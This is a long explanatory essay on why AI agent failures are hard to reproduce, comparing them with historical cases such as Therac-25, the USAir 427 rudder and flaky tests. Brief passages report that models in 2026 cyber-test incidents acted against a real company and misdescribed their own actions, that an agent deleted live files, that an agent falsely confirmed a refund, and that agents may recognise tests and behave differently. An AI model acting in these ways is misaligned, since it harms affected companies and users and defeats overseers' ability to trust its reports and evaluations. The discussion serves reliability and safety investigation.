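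At first the complaints looked like normal variation. The three bugs overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's internal checks missed the problem for weeks. The company opened an incident in early September, about a month after the first bug appeared, and it says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

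Such a bug can be hard to detect in an average failure rate. Suppose requests normally fail 10% of the time, and a bug raises this to 50% for the requests it affects. If it affects 1% of requests, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.4%, and engineers would need about 90,000 requests from before the change and 90,000 from after to detect it reliably. If it affects 16%, they need about 435 from each period. But if they compare the faulty servers with the healthy ones, 17 requests from each group are enough.

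Engineers should therefore check whether failures cluster before attributing them to chance. Suppose eight requests have failed, and five of them went through one server that handles a tenth of the traffic. If failures were spread at random, that server would get five or more of the eight only about once in 2,300 cases. Even after checking a total of 50 servers, versions and times of day, an engineer would find a cluster this strong by luck only about 2% of the time.

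Engineers might not have needed statistics for the compiler bug. In a comment that InfoQ quotes, the programmer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on model evaluations. The step that narrows the choice of tokens is ordinary code with a known right answer, so engineers can test it without running an agent.

Similar faults occur in other software that serves models. *Ekka* (2026) collected 70 reports of silent errors in such software, and the most common symptom, in about 44% of them, was plausible but less accurate text. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that normal monitoring misses these faults because the server still reports each request as successful, and warns that public bug reports underrepresent them for the same reason.

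### The Claude Code reports of 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product, none of which altered the model.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
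- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final reply. This reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it struggled at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept the model fixed and tested 35 releases of another coding agent's harness. Every change that they identified as the cause of a drop in quality had passed the project's automated checks, and users tended to blame the model.

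The memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so no number of tests in fresh sessions would have revealed it. Within Anthropic, two unrelated experiments also hid it. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

Fixing one problem can cause another, as the word limits did. Anthropic added them because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much, and several weeks of tests showed no harm. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time to measure its effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, an engineer would need about 2,900 independent runs with each version to detect it reliably. Running the same tasks with both versions could reduce that number.

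Transcripts were another way to notice the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it describes broadly the same symptoms.

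## How earlier investigators handled failures they could not repeat

Investigators in other fields have dealt for decades with failures that, like Anthropic's memory bug, did not show up in tests. Some prevented a recurrence without reproducing the original failure.

### Software faults that disappear on a second try

Tandem Computers built systems that kept running when a part failed. Gray (1985) used Tandem's records in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* to argue that two kinds of bug need different treatment. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes the same failure every time. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when a programmer repeats the operation or examines it closely. For example, two processes may cause a failure only if they change the same data at the same moment.

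Gray expected most bugs in mature software to be Heisenbugs, because testing removes the Bohrbugs first. To check, Gray read the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues printing jobs, on several dozen systems. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected an error, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of 132 faults was a Bohrbug, so retrying worked more than 99% of the time.

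That figure comes from one program and covers only the errors that a process detected. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system whose recovery routines kept it running in 76% of cases.

Besides retrying, Tandem's method required each process to stop as soon as it detected an error, before the damage could spread. The system also had to undo half-finished work, which it did with transactions, groups of operations that either all take effect or have no effect. Conventional systems failed every week or two. Tandem's customers reported about one failure per system every 7.8 years, or every 3.8 years if half of all failures went unreported, even though Gray guessed that Tandem's software still had several thousand bugs.

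Agents often lack both safeguards. In the September deletion, the script finished before the agent detected anything wrong, and the developer had no transaction to roll back.

The second attempt also has to differ from the first in some way. Gray points out that two processors running the same instructions in lockstep give no protection against software bugs, because both fail in the same way. Deterministic serving would have the same drawback for an agent. (Debuggers such as rr take the opposite approach and record a Heisenbug so that programmers can replay it.)

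Later researchers refined Gray's two categories. In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. They contrast Bohrbugs with Mandelbugs, which seem to behave chaotically and are named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A Mandelbug may depend on what other programs are doing, or it may corrupt data long before anyone sees a failure. They treat a Heisenbug, in the strict sense of a bug that changes when a programmer probes it, as a type of Mandelbug.

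Mandelbugs made up very roughly 20% to 40% of faults in the spacecraft study and in a later case study of commercial software. Other published counts range from 15% to 80%. All are well below Gray's 99% (131 out of 132), probably in part because he counted entries in an error log, where one bug can appear many times, while later researchers counted distinct faults.

Some Mandelbugs make a failure more likely the longer a program runs. The Patriot missile-defence system had such a bug in its timekeeping, which made its aim drift the longer it ran. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Restarting the system took about a minute and would have reset the error. Four days before the attack, the project office had warned users about "very long runtimes" but had not told them how often to restart. The corrected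 software arrived the day after the attack.

*Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) argues that engineers can often deal with Mandelbugs by changing the conditions in which a program runs, for example by restarting it. This is cheaper than the older approach of paying separate teams to write several versions of the same program.

### Tests that fail now and then

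Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied 201 likely repairs of flaky tests in 51 open-source projects and identified the cause in 161 cases (*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, 2014). Three causes accounted for 77% of those cases.

| Cause | Tests | Repairs that removed the flakiness completely |
|---|---|---|
| The test doesn't wait properly for a result | 74 | 32 |
| Threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfere with each other | 32 | 32 |
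| The result depends on the order in which tests run | 19 | 19 |

In one example of the first type, a test started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online. The test failed whenever the server took longer to start. The developers fixed it by making the test wait up to three minutes for the server's reply. In 20 other cases, developers only added or lengthened a fixed pause. None of those repairs removed the flakiness, because a slow enough machine could still take longer than the new pause.

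Luo and colleagues also looked for ways to trigger each failure deliberately. By their analysis, an engineer could make 63 of the 74 tests in the first group fail by inserting a single delay in the right place. This is far more efficient than rerunning a test until it happens to fail. Investigators of agents do something similar when they restore a transcript to just before a harmful action.

Rerunning can also lead engineers to ignore a real bug. At the time of the study, Google reran each failed test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed even once. A test that fails on half of all runs because of a real bug would get this label 99.9% of the time. Of the repairs Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the program and not just the test, and nearly all of those fixed a real bug.

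### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL repeatedly failed to reproduce the problem and drew the wrong conclusions.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not make it fail. It improved the switch anyway and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns a few months later, this claim helped convince the hospital that the machine could not have caused them.

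On 21 March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, who was prescribed 180 rads of radiation received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without seeing that message again. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw Malfunction 54 while treating another man, and both patients eventually died of their injuries.

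The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After a lot of effort, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The operator had entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back to correct it. The failure occurred only if she finished the correction within about eight seconds. The next day, AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

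The fault worked like this:

1. One part of the program read the original entry and set the beam for X-rays. That mode uses about 100 times the current of electron treatment, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbs most of it.
2. The program then spent about eight seconds adjusting the magnets, and during most of that time it ignored corrections.
3. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and turned the machine's turntable to the electron position, where there is no filter.
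4. The operator switched on the beam, and the patient received the high current without the filter.

An experienced operator who typed quickly was more likely to cause an overdose than an engineer who typed slowly, so AECL's engineers could have run thousands of slow tests without a failure.

Correcting this fault did not make the machine safe. In January 1987, a second patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different bug. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a setup routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed "set" at that moment could switch on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

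Investigators could not reproduce the Yakima accident. Instead, the hospital's physicist exposed a film with the turntable in the suspected position, and the result seemed to match a film left under the patient by mistake. AECL then found the counter bug by checking the software. This was enough to explain the accident, although nobody had again pressed the button at the moment that triggered the bug.

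The Therac-20, an older machine, had the same editing bug as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, and a physicist eventually traced this to the bug. Nobody was hurt, because separate electrical circuits kept the beam from switching on. AECL left out many of these protections when it designed the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In the terms used for the September deletion, fast typing was the trigger and the missing circuits were a standing condition.

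The final repair included an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing. These protect patients from bugs that nobody has found yet. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug," so they recommend such safeguards over removing bugs one at a time.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, adds an objection to the use of probabilities, arguing that engineers who knew enough about a software flaw to calculate its probability would know enough to fix it. AECL's early safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. Leveson's objection is weaker for agents, because an engineer can measure a failure rate by running the agent many times without understanding the flaw. The objection still applies to untested conditions.

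### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737 approaching Pittsburgh, went out of control and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took four and a half years to determine the probable cause, in what was then its longest aviation investigation.

The flight recorder had stored only 11 types of data, which did not include the rudder's position. Investigators used computer simulations to work out which rudder movements could have produced the recorded flight path. They also listened to the cockpit recording for signs of how hard the pilots were straining at the controls. The rudder seemed to have swung as far as it could go, and investigators had to determine whether a pilot or a fault had moved it.

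Investigators suspected the rudder's hydraulic control valve, which has one sliding part inside another. If the outer part jams away from its normal position, the inner one can move too far and send fluid the wrong way, so that the rudder turns left when the pilot presses the right pedal.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Probable Cause* describes an important test prompted by a valve designer named Vick, who remembered a prototype sticking 30 years earlier when hot fluid hit cold metal. The NTSB had not tried this on the valve from flight 427 because the pilots had not mentioned a hydraulic problem. When engineers chilled the valve and pumped hot fluid into it, it jammed briefly. The temperature difference was more extreme than they expected in flight, so the test showed only that a jam was possible.

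Two other flights strengthened the case. A United Airlines 737 had crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, and the NTSB had originally reported the cause as undetermined. In June 1996, the rudder of an Eastwind Airlines 737 suddenly moved on approach to Richmond, Virginia, but the crew regained control and landed. Investigators could question these pilots and examine an intact aircraft. The NTSB (1996) record of the incident gives the same probable cause as for flight 427, a jammed outer slide and a rudder that most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command.

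The NTSB never found out what had jammed the valves, but it found that a valve could jam without leaving obvious physical evidence (FAA, 2022). Boeing objected that a theory can become a probable cause only if there is "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence for it, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. The pilots' union agreed with the NTSB that the valve was to blame.

Boeing's objection is partly reasonable, because the simulations could not show who or what had moved the rudder. But it's harder to blame pilots for three similar events on three aircraft, especially when one crew survived to describe what happened.

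The remedy did not depend on settling this argument, because Boeing redesigned the valve so that a jam, whatever its cause, should no longer reverse the rudder. The NTSB also wanted a backup way of controlling the rudder, better pilot training in recovering from unusual positions, and flight recorders that store more data. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a new rudder control system.

Waiting for more accidents would have been a poor way to test these changes. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s* gives Boeing's estimate that a 737 took off every six seconds, or about 5.3 million times a year. Three suspected reversals in just over five years therefore works out to roughly one in nine million flights. By the rule of three, airlines would have needed about five more years without a reversal to show from the record alone that reversals had become less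 frequent.

### Operators who do well one day and badly the next

A skilled person can do the same task correctly hundreds of times and then make a serious mistake. Investigators can't rerun the accident to observe the mistake again. Since the 1960s, engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate how likely such mistakes are under given conditions.

One well-known method is HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. The analyst starts with a typical error probability for the kind of task, such as 0.02 for routine, well-practised work that needs little skill. Each condition that makes errors more likely has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of it applies:

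error probability = basic probability × product of [(multiplier − 1) × share that applies + 1]

Suppose an operator does routine work with a confusing display and little time to notice mistakes. Confusing feedback has a multiplier of 4, and the analyst decides that 100% of it applies. Shortage of time has a multiplier of 11, and the analyst decides that 10% of it applies, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2. (Both percentages are invented.) The estimate is 0.02 × 4 × 2, or 16%. A better display would reduce this to 4% without any change to the operator.

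In a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out an earlier method for cases where a second person checks the first. If each misses an error 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if the first person strongly influences the checker, Swain and Guttmann raise the checker's chance of also missing it to (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%. Both then miss the error about once in 200 cases.

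These methods let engineers include people in a plant's safety calculations and see which conditions are worth improving. The numbers are often based on expert judgement, though, and different analysts have reached very different estimates for the same task.

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel question whether it helps to look for a human error at all. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Dekker treats an apparent error as a sign of deeper trouble in the system and asks investigators to work out why the action made sense to the person at the time. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust how they work to cope with time pressure and incomplete information. These adjustments usually make things go well, but occasionally several combine to cause an accident.

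The first Tyler accident fits this description. When the console showed Malfunction 54, the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired at the patient again. An investigator who simply blamed her would miss the circumstances. Leveson and Turner report that the machine often paused for harmless reasons, and that one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator had learned in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. That day the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken, so she could not tell that the patient was hurt.

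Pressing the key was normal practice and had kept treatments on schedule many times. AECL's final changes made the machine stop completely after such a malfunction and replaced its cryptic messages with clear ones. Disciplining or replacing the operator would have left the next operator with the same misleading display.

Gray had reached a similar conclusion about computer operators. They reported 41 critical mistakes in over 1,300 years of combined system operation, which Gray found remarkably few. Gray wrote, "We can't hope for better people," and recommended simpler systems that needed less human intervention.

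Hollnagel's approach is harder to test than HEART because it doesn't predict how often an accident will happen. It is most useful for finding conditions that investigators would otherwise overlook. To find them, investigators have to study successful work as well as accidents, because pressing the key looks reckless only to someone who doesn't know how often operators did it safely.

### What agent investigators lack and what they gain

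AECL could find the Therac-25's counter bug by reading its code, and Boeing could redesign a valve in the 737, but engineers can't yet find and edit a bad decision in a model in the same way. Both machines also stayed much the same during the investigations, whereas a provider can change a model partway through one.

The Tyler operator's memory was essential to reproducing the overdose. An agent's account of its own actions is less dependable, as the cyber-test incidents showed, but a good transcript makes up for much of this. The investigators of flight 427 had no record as complete as a transcript, so they had to infer what the pilots did with the rudder pedals.

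Engineers' biggest advantage over earlier investigators is that they can rerun an agent thousands of times. The NTSB had three flights to compare, while an engineer can resample one step of an agent's run a hundred times in an afternoon. Unlike a human operator, the restored agent doesn't remember the accident, so the memory can't make it more careful.

Engineers can also measure effects that human reliability analysts usually have to estimate. For example, in Anthropic's experiment with the access banner, leaving the banner out had a multiplier of about three, although this figure applies only to Opus 4.7 at one point in one run.

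## Whether these are a different kind of failure or only harder to study

Suppose an agent wrongly approves refunds on 4% of runs. Many engineers would treat this like any other intermittent fault and look for the conditions that make it likely. Others think there is no separate fault behind such a failure, so investigators can only measure the rate and reduce it. The two groups would write different incident reports and stop investigating at different points.

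### The case for a familiar kind of failure

On this view, an agent's failure rates depend on conditions that engineers can find and change. Heisenbugs and human mistakes are also intermittent, and investigators have learned to deal with both. The replays of the 2026 cyber-test incidents fit this view well, since a single notice about access cut Opus 4.7's actions against a real company by about two thirds.

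*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the car industry's safety standard for electronics, reached an early version of this conclusion about machine learning in cars. Machine learning has some faults of its own, such as a bad training set, but the paper finds nothing new in how the failures appear, since most software fails by giving the wrong output for some input. That is easier to accept for a component that recognises road signs than for an agent, whose output could be almost any command.

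*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one agent system running continuously in real use. Nearly every incident had a trigger, something that amplified it and something that concealed it. One underlying pattern appeared at least 28 times, so the paper treats silent failure as a class of bug. Problems stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest-lived ones arose where two parts of the system met, such as the stored code and the deployed copy. Engineers can repair such faults in the ordinary way, but a study of one system can't show how common they are elsewhere.

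*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether a condition causes a mistake by giving the agent new tasks that share the condition but differ in other ways. If the condition is the cause, the mistake should return. If it doesn't, either the condition wasn't the cause or the mistake is too rare to show up in a few new tasks.

### The case for a different kind

Engineers fix an ordinary program by changing the faulty part and leaving the rest alone. In an agent, the same model and prompt produce both the good run and the bad one, so there seems to be no separate faulty part to remove. A new prompt may lower the failure rate, but engineers can never declare the failure fixed. They also can't list an agent's possible failures in advance, and the agent may detect that it is being tested.

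In *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, the blogger Tian Pan imagines an agent that told a customer a refund had gone through when it hadn't. When engineers replay the recorded request, the agent gets it right nine times out of ten. Pan then applies the "five whys", a method in which investigators keep asking why until they reach something they can fix. The agent gave the wrong answer because the model generated an approval, the model did that because it sampled those tokens, and it could sample them because the probabilities allowed it. The last answer is true but gives engineers nothing to fix. Pan compares the question to asking why a coin came up tails, and concludes that such a system has "no bugs in the classical sense — only rates". An honest report might state that engineers had cut false approvals from an estimated 4% to 0.3%.

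The coin comparison works for explaining why one run failed and the next didn't, but it works less well for explaining why the agent fails on 4% of runs instead of 0.3%, because that question has answers. Pan gives some of them: the customer's record was ambiguous, the prompt never stated that the agent couldn't approve refunds, and the tool that checks eligibility responded before the one that checks authorisation. Engineers can change each of these standing conditions, so Pan rejects the search for a single root cause but still looks for causes. This part of the argument isn't specific to AI, and Pan credits earlier writers on accidents, such as Richard Cook, who argued that failures in complex systems always need several faults.

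A failure that looks like chance may come from ordinary code, so "only rates" also goes too far. InfoQ described three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers erratic in 2025 and at first looked like normal variation. Among bug reports about agent software, *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found 108 silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacted a long transcript, then wrote a new plan and waited for the user instead of continuing its edits. Such bugs can be hard to reproduce because they may need a long context, a complicated workspace and a particular sequence of model behaviour.

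Huo and colleagues take a position between the two views. They argue that correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can have several acceptable answers. But they want to adapt existing methods such as property-based testing, which checks that every output obeys a rule instead of comparing each output with one expected answer.

### Random and systematic failures

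IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, already gives safety engineers a formal way to sort failures into two kinds. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the classification in full.

Every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, or in Ladkin's words, "your kit breaks." A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

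According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee counted only random failures when calculating failure rates, because it thought a design change could fix systematic ones permanently.

An agent's failure doesn't fit neatly into either group.

| | Random hardware failure | Systematic failure | Agent that deletes live files on 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A part wears out | Design, procedures or documentation | Training, prompt, tools and permissions |
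| Recreating the cause | – | Brings the failure back | Brings it back about one time in ten |
| Failure rate | Fairly predictable | Not accurately predictable | Predictable while the set-up stays the same |
| Design change | – | Can eliminate the failure | Removing access can eliminate it; a new prompt may only make it rarer |

A model doesn't wear out, so under IEC 61508 its failures must be systematic. But the relation between a failure and its cause is hardly deterministic if the same conditions usually produce a good run. ISO/TR 12489, another reliability document, would class these failures as random. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, quotes the ISO/TR 12489 definition, which counts people's errors in routine work as random. The entry adds that systematic failures happen with a probability of 1 once their conditions are met.

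Researchers have disagreed about machine learning in the same way. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reasons that IEC 61508 would classify all machine learning faults as systematic, but notes that the standard isn't explicit. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) holds that AI adds random dangerous failures caused by the software's own behaviour, and suggests counting them against the budget for random failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) and *VEDLIoT* (2022) also reject the assumption that software has only systematic faults.

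Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defends the view that these failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design. A race condition, in which two threads wrongly use the same variable at the same moment, looks random but is a design problem. Khlaaf argues that methods built for parts that wear out don't help engineers find such problems, in ordinary software or in AI. A measured failure rate of 4% has the same weakness, because engineers can't work out from it what to redesign.

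A new edition of the standard may settle the official classification. It is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The IEC draft clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope, listing it as a class of software technology. The classification will affect which methods engineers have to use, but it can't show whether agent failures are a different kind of failure.

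### Littlewood's reply

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, has argued since the 1970s that ordinary software also fails at random in the sense that matters to its users. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), call the word "systematic" somewhat misleading when applied to software failures. The word describes how a fault causes a failure. A program that fails on one exact combination of input, internal state and timing will fail on that combination every time. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which of them will expose a fault, so failures appear at random and engineers need probabilities to describe them.

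Littlewood defended this in a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Tudor (2015) objected that unpredictable inputs don't show that the program is random, only that "the world is a messy place". In Tudor's view, a program either works in its context or it doesn't, and failure statistics cost industry money without making software safer. Littlewood answered that if a program's faults are triggered at random, its failures are random too. The two largely agreed about how programs behave but disagreed about whether failure rates are useful.

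Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies similar reasoning to a neural network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The trained network is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same image. It still has a failure probability, because the images it will receive are uncertain:

failure probability = Σₓ w(x) × Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the chance that image x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. In Pai's example, engineers can then limit the sign detector to two failures in 10,000 flights.

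Littlewood's reply weakens one argument for a difference in kind. Ordinary programs also have failure rates, so having one doesn't make agents unusual. Agents do differ in that they can succeed on one run and fail on another with the same stated input.

### Whether the randomness is in the system

That difference disappears if the formula includes the inputs that nobody states. Let u stand for everything else that affects the run, such as the random numbers used in sampling and the load on the server. If u doesn't depend on the task, then

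failure probability = Σₓ Σᵤ w(x, u) × Pr(x) × Pr(u).

The agent does the same thing every time when x and u are both fixed. Software that stores its sampling noise can repeat its random draws, and Thinking Machines Lab describes a typical server as deterministic given all its users' requests. So the randomness mostly reflects what engineers don't know about a run. The same mechanism in the same state can produce both good and bad runs only if the state leaves out u.

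In practice, though, knowing u may not help much. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which deletes live files on 10% of runs in folders with junctions, does so when one random number comes out above 0.9. The failure then requires both a junction and a high number. An engineer can eliminate this failure by removing the junctions. But learning that high numbers are dangerous isn't useful, because slightly different wording could make the low numbers dangerous instead.

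Once understood, an ordinary race condition is easier to repair than an agent's failure. The harmful timings all involve two threads touching the same data at once, so a lock can rule them all out. The random numbers that make an agent fail may have no such feature in common.

Engineers can tell which situation they are in by checking whether the failures cluster around a condition such as a server or a software version. If they do, some of the apparent randomness came from not knowing about that condition, and engineers can change it, as in Anthropic's case in 2025. If only the sampling draws predict the failures, engineers should treat the remaining failures as chance.

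### Whether a draw can be a cause

A particular random draw can trigger a failure, but it can't be the root cause, because the next run will have a new draw. Finding the trigger is still useful if engineers can add a check at the step where it occurred, or if a customer wants to know why a particular refund went wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, questions whether failures even have a single decisive draw. Lee used data from a benchmark in which 22 models tried 108 tasks three times each. About 22.5% of the model–task pairs had mixed results, and Lee compared the good and bad runs within those pairs. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used, and scored every run by how closely its tools matched the list:

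score = tools in both sets / tools in either set

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The difference was not clear in the first half of a run and became statistically significant only three quarters of the way through. A call to a tool outside the list made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually into failure.

However, the average gap can widen gradually even if each run goes wrong suddenly. If one run breaks at step 5, another at step 11 and a third at step 16, the average gap grows a little at a time. Lee's data are therefore good evidence against a decisive choice that usually comes early, but not against each run having one at some point. Using unusual tools may also be a symptom, since an agent already in trouble may try something different.

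In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted two agents from intermediate points in individual failed coding runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Four models also read the transcripts and labelled the first mistake. At 66% of the labelled steps, the chance of success didn't drop, and the models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers.

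This is a strong reason not to rely on a reader to find the trigger. It doesn't show that the labelled mistakes were harmless, because restarts, like resampling in general, miss a mistake the agent makes almost every time.

Many more curves like these could show whether failures are sudden or gradual. If the chance of success usually drops sharply at one step, it makes sense to look for a decisive draw. If it declines over many steps, it makes more sense for engineers to monitor the whole run and intervene when it goes off course.

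### How far a measured rate carries over

IEC 61508 treats the rates of random hardware failures as fairly predictable and the rates of systematic failures as unpredictable. By this test, an agent's failures look random in a fixed set-up and systematic when the set-up changes. In the cyber-test replays, one sentence could make the difference between a model always stopping and never stopping, and two closely related models attacked at very different rates.

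Ordinary software has this problem too. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that a good record supports a forecast only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. For example, an unusual combination of inputs can switch some programs into a maintenance mode in which the normal functions routinely fail, and records of normal use wouldn't reveal this. In another case, a developer told assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS at all, but it soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer.

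Unstable failure rates are therefore weak evidence that agents have a different kind of failure, but they may well be a bigger problem for agents. An agent reads free text, and almost any sentence in it could act like the unusual combination that switches on the maintenance mode.

Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For an agent, this might be clearing old folders in a sandbox, using one model version and a fixed set of tools. A failure rate is meaningful for a job defined this narrowly, but not for a general-purpose model as a whole.

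Engineers could test how well failure rates generalize to new settings by measuring how often a failure occurs in several settings, then forecasting its rate in another before measuring it there. If the forecasts are usually accurate, the rate describes the agent; otherwise, each rate describes only the test that produced it.

### Whether human error is the right comparison

Ezell and colleagues base their method for analysing incidents partly on the study of human error. They sort an agent's mistakes into failures to observe, understand, decide and act. A coding agent adding payments to a website fails to observe if it overlooks existing code that does part of the job, and fails to understand if it doesn't realise that the site must bill subscribers regularly. The researchers use these labels to suggest explanations that investigators can check, without assuming that an agent thinks like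 a person.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, think that comparing AI mistakes to human ones can mislead. People's mistakes cluster in subjects they know little about, become more common when they are tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's mistakes are spread more evenly and that it sounds equally confident when it is badly wrong. Safeguards that work for people may therefore miss a model's mistakes. They also note that people's answers to opinion polls depend on the wording, as a model's answers do, and that some of the tricks that fool people also fool models.

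The claim that failures are evenly spread looks too strong for the agents of 2026. On the benchmarks with repeated runs, most failures recurred on the same task, and some agents were unreliable on one group of tasks and steady on another. The warning about confidence has better support, because the models in the cyber-test incidents described their own behaviour poorly.

The comparison is also limited because a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Two employees might make the same mistake for different reasons, but copies of a model share weights and probably weaknesses, so they are poor checks on one another.

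Researchers could test the comparison between agents and human operators by measuring how much conditions such as unclear tool messages or a nearly exhausted token budget multiply an agent's failure rate. If the multipliers were about the same across models and tasks, engineers could use tables of them, like those for human operators. If they changed with every model, the comparison would be useful mainly as a source of ideas.

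### Failures nobody listed and agents that notice the test

*ProbeAgent* sorts 1,244 failures, collected from 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, into 536 failure modes. That is an average of only 2.3 failures per mode, so a longer search would probably find many more modes. But the number of modes also depends on how finely the program divides the failures, so it can't show that the list would never end.

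Engineers don't need a complete list of failures to prevent the worst results. They can't predict every script that would destroy a project, but they can list the folders to protect. Khlaaf similarly explains that safety assessments start from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, rather than individual failures.

Test recognition is harder to match with earlier failures. A Heisenbug may vanish under a debugger because the debugger changes something like the timing. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them, but an agent can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. The closest comparison is with people, who may work more carefully when an inspector is watching.

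Repeated tests can estimate an agent's failure rate in real use only if it behaves the same way in tests. If it doesn't, more runs will make the estimate of its failure rate in tests more precise, but won't show how often it fails in real use. If investigators can neither compare test runs with real ones nor build a test that the agent can't tell from real work, this part of the case that these are a different kind of failure is strong.

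### What each view means in practice

| | A familiar kind of failure | A different kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What to write under "root cause" | The standing conditions, and how much each one matters | The failure rate, and what influences it |
| When the failure is fixed | When the condition is gone or the rate is below an agreed limit | Never completely, but the rate and the damage can become acceptable |
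| What to do if nobody can reproduce it | Keep looking for a hidden condition | Estimate the highest plausible rate and make changes anyway |
| Main danger | Spending months on a trigger that was only chance | Dismissing a real bug as chance |

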